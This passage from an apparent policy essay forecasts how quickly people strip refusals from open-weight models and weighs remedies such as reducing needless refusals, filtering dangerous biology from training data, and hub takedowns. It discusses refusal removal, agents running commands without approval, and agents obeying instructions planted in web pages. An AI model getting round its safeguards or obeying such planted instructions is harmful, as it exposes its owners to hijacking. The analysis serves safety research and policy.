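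Giving users what they want may work less well for AI than it perhaps did for Sony. Each new console required new hacks, so hackers had to stay interested, whereas a published method for suppressing refusals works on many models with little change. People would have less reason to alter a more permissive model, but they could still do it in minutes.

### Forecasts for open-weight models and agents

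The forecasts below follow from the pressure model and the earlier cases, and all run to 31 December 2027. The probabilities are rough judgements, and each forecast has a result that would prove it wrong.

| Forecast | Refuted if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Of the three open-source agent programs with the most GitHub stars that can use local models, at least two run routine commands by default without asking a person | Two or more ask by default | 85% |
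| OpenClaw still requires the owner's approval by default before a stranger can talk to the agent | The default changes | 80% |
| Of the next ten open-weight models with trained refusals to pass 100,000 downloads on Hugging Face in their first month, at least eight have a public version with refusals suppressed within seven days | Three or more take longer | 85% |
| Among those ten models, the ones that refuse more harmless requests have more uncensored versions for each ordinary fine-tune | The rank correlation is zero or negative | 60% |
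| In a random sample of 200 uncensored versions of models released in 2027, fewer than 5% remove refusals on a single subject and keep the rest | 5% or more do | 85% |
| No hobbyist restores the biology that a developer filtered out of a large language model and publishes the result | An independent test with harmless questions confirms one such release | 80% |
| In published tests of at least five models, most abliterated versions obey instructions planted in web pages more often than the originals | Half or fewer do | 55% |

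Some of these forecasts would be poor tests of demand even if they came true. If people suppress refusals within a week, the ease of doing so or the existence of a ready-made tool would explain it just as well as demand. The forecast about agent programs is fairly likely to come true because OpenClaw has already made the change. It could still fail if, say, a widely reported accident led maintainers to bring the prompts back, which would be good evidence that exposure can outweigh convenience.

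The comparison between models that refuse more and less is the most informative. If demand matters much, a model that often refuses harmless requests should attract more uncensored versions than an equally popular one that doesn't. If the automated tool has made removal routine for every notable release, there should be no such difference. Dividing the number of uncensored versions by the number of ordinary fine-tunes adjusts for how often people modify each model for any purpose, which may fully explain why there are so few altered Phi models. Ten models are too few for a firm answer, and the 60% figure reflects doubt about which explanation is right.

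OpenClaw's check on strangers tests whether people leave unobtrusive safeguards alone. If the maintainers dropped it without complaints from users, that idea would look much weaker.

Resistance to planted instructions is especially important for agents. Users have no reason to want an agent that obeys a stranger's web page, so there is almost no demand to remove this safeguard. But nobody has shown whether suppressing refusals also weakens it. If it does, owners who only wanted fewer refusals will have made their own agents easier to hijack. Finding that it doesn't would be an encouraging sign that a safeguard can remain in the weights after people remove refusals.

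Anyone who checks these forecasts should save the models' pages as they come out, because hubs and uploaders delete files.

### Three possible remedies

Developers could reduce the pressure to remove safeguards by making their models refuse fewer harmless requests. In the invented example, suppose they cut the blocked requests from 20 per user each month to two. The person who removes the safeguard would then receive $20 a month, and $200 of work would take ten months to pay off instead of one, so many people wouldn't bother. But if a tool has cut the cost to $1, the work would still pay for itself within two days.

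This fits what has happened since 2023. Newer models generally refuse less, yet people have made more uncensored versions. The change is still worthwhile because most users never alter a model and would benefit from it. It should also do more for safeguards that take real effort to remove. It won't satisfy people who object to refusals on principle, and it has limits where attackers and defenders ask for the same thing.

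Developers have a better opportunity with agents, because they can interrupt users less without giving up the protection. Automatic review and sandboxes replace a prompt that users want to turn off with a check they may hardly notice. Users who run an agent locally can still disable the check, but they have less reason to.

The main problem in the worked example is that the 50 users get the removal they want without having to do the work themselves. Separating the safeguards against severe harm from the rest would address this. The best available way to separate them is to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, which adds little to the cost of training.

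Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive security. Removing what an attacker needs to know could make the model useless to a defender. Filtering may work better against sexual images of children, because a developer can leave either sexual material or children out of the training data, though Stability AI's users disliked the result.

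Separation also fails if a capable rival model lacks the filter, as happened to Stable Diffusion 2.0. For separation to work, most developers of leading models would have to filter, which current law doesn't require. Zhang notes that governments have mostly required transparency about biological and cyber risks, as California and the European Union do, rather than specific technical measures.

Hubs could act against the few accounts that repackage most uncensored models. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey, so they look like a much easier target than the thousand or more people who produce the originals. The top 5% of providers also account for over 60% of downloads, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

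Deleting all three accounts would still leave about 3,960 compressed copies of 3,471 original models. That is slightly more than one each on average, though some models would have none and others would have dozens. Somebody else could also take over the work, which is partly automated. One of the three accounts mostly converts ordinary models, so banning it would inconvenience many people who never wanted an uncensored one.

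Takedowns can still reduce casual use, as Civitai's ban on models of real people may have done. The pressure model assumes that copying takes almost no effort, but a takedown can make it harder for people who don't know where else to look. Takedowns have little effect on a criminal who does know, or on a company such as Abliteration that can make its own version. Hubs would also have to decide how to treat legitimate users. A researcher at a counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use altered models to simulate possible attacks.

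Of the three remedies, separation offers the most protection against rare but severe harm, because it works even if people remove refusals. But developers have to do it before release, so it can't help with models people have already downloaded. Reducing needless refusals would benefit far more people but probably wouldn't prevent many removals. Only action against redistributors can affect existing models, and hubs could test it on a small scale by removing one large account's uncensored copies and tracking downloads of the same models elsewhere for six months. This would show how much of the demand moves to other sources and how much disappears.
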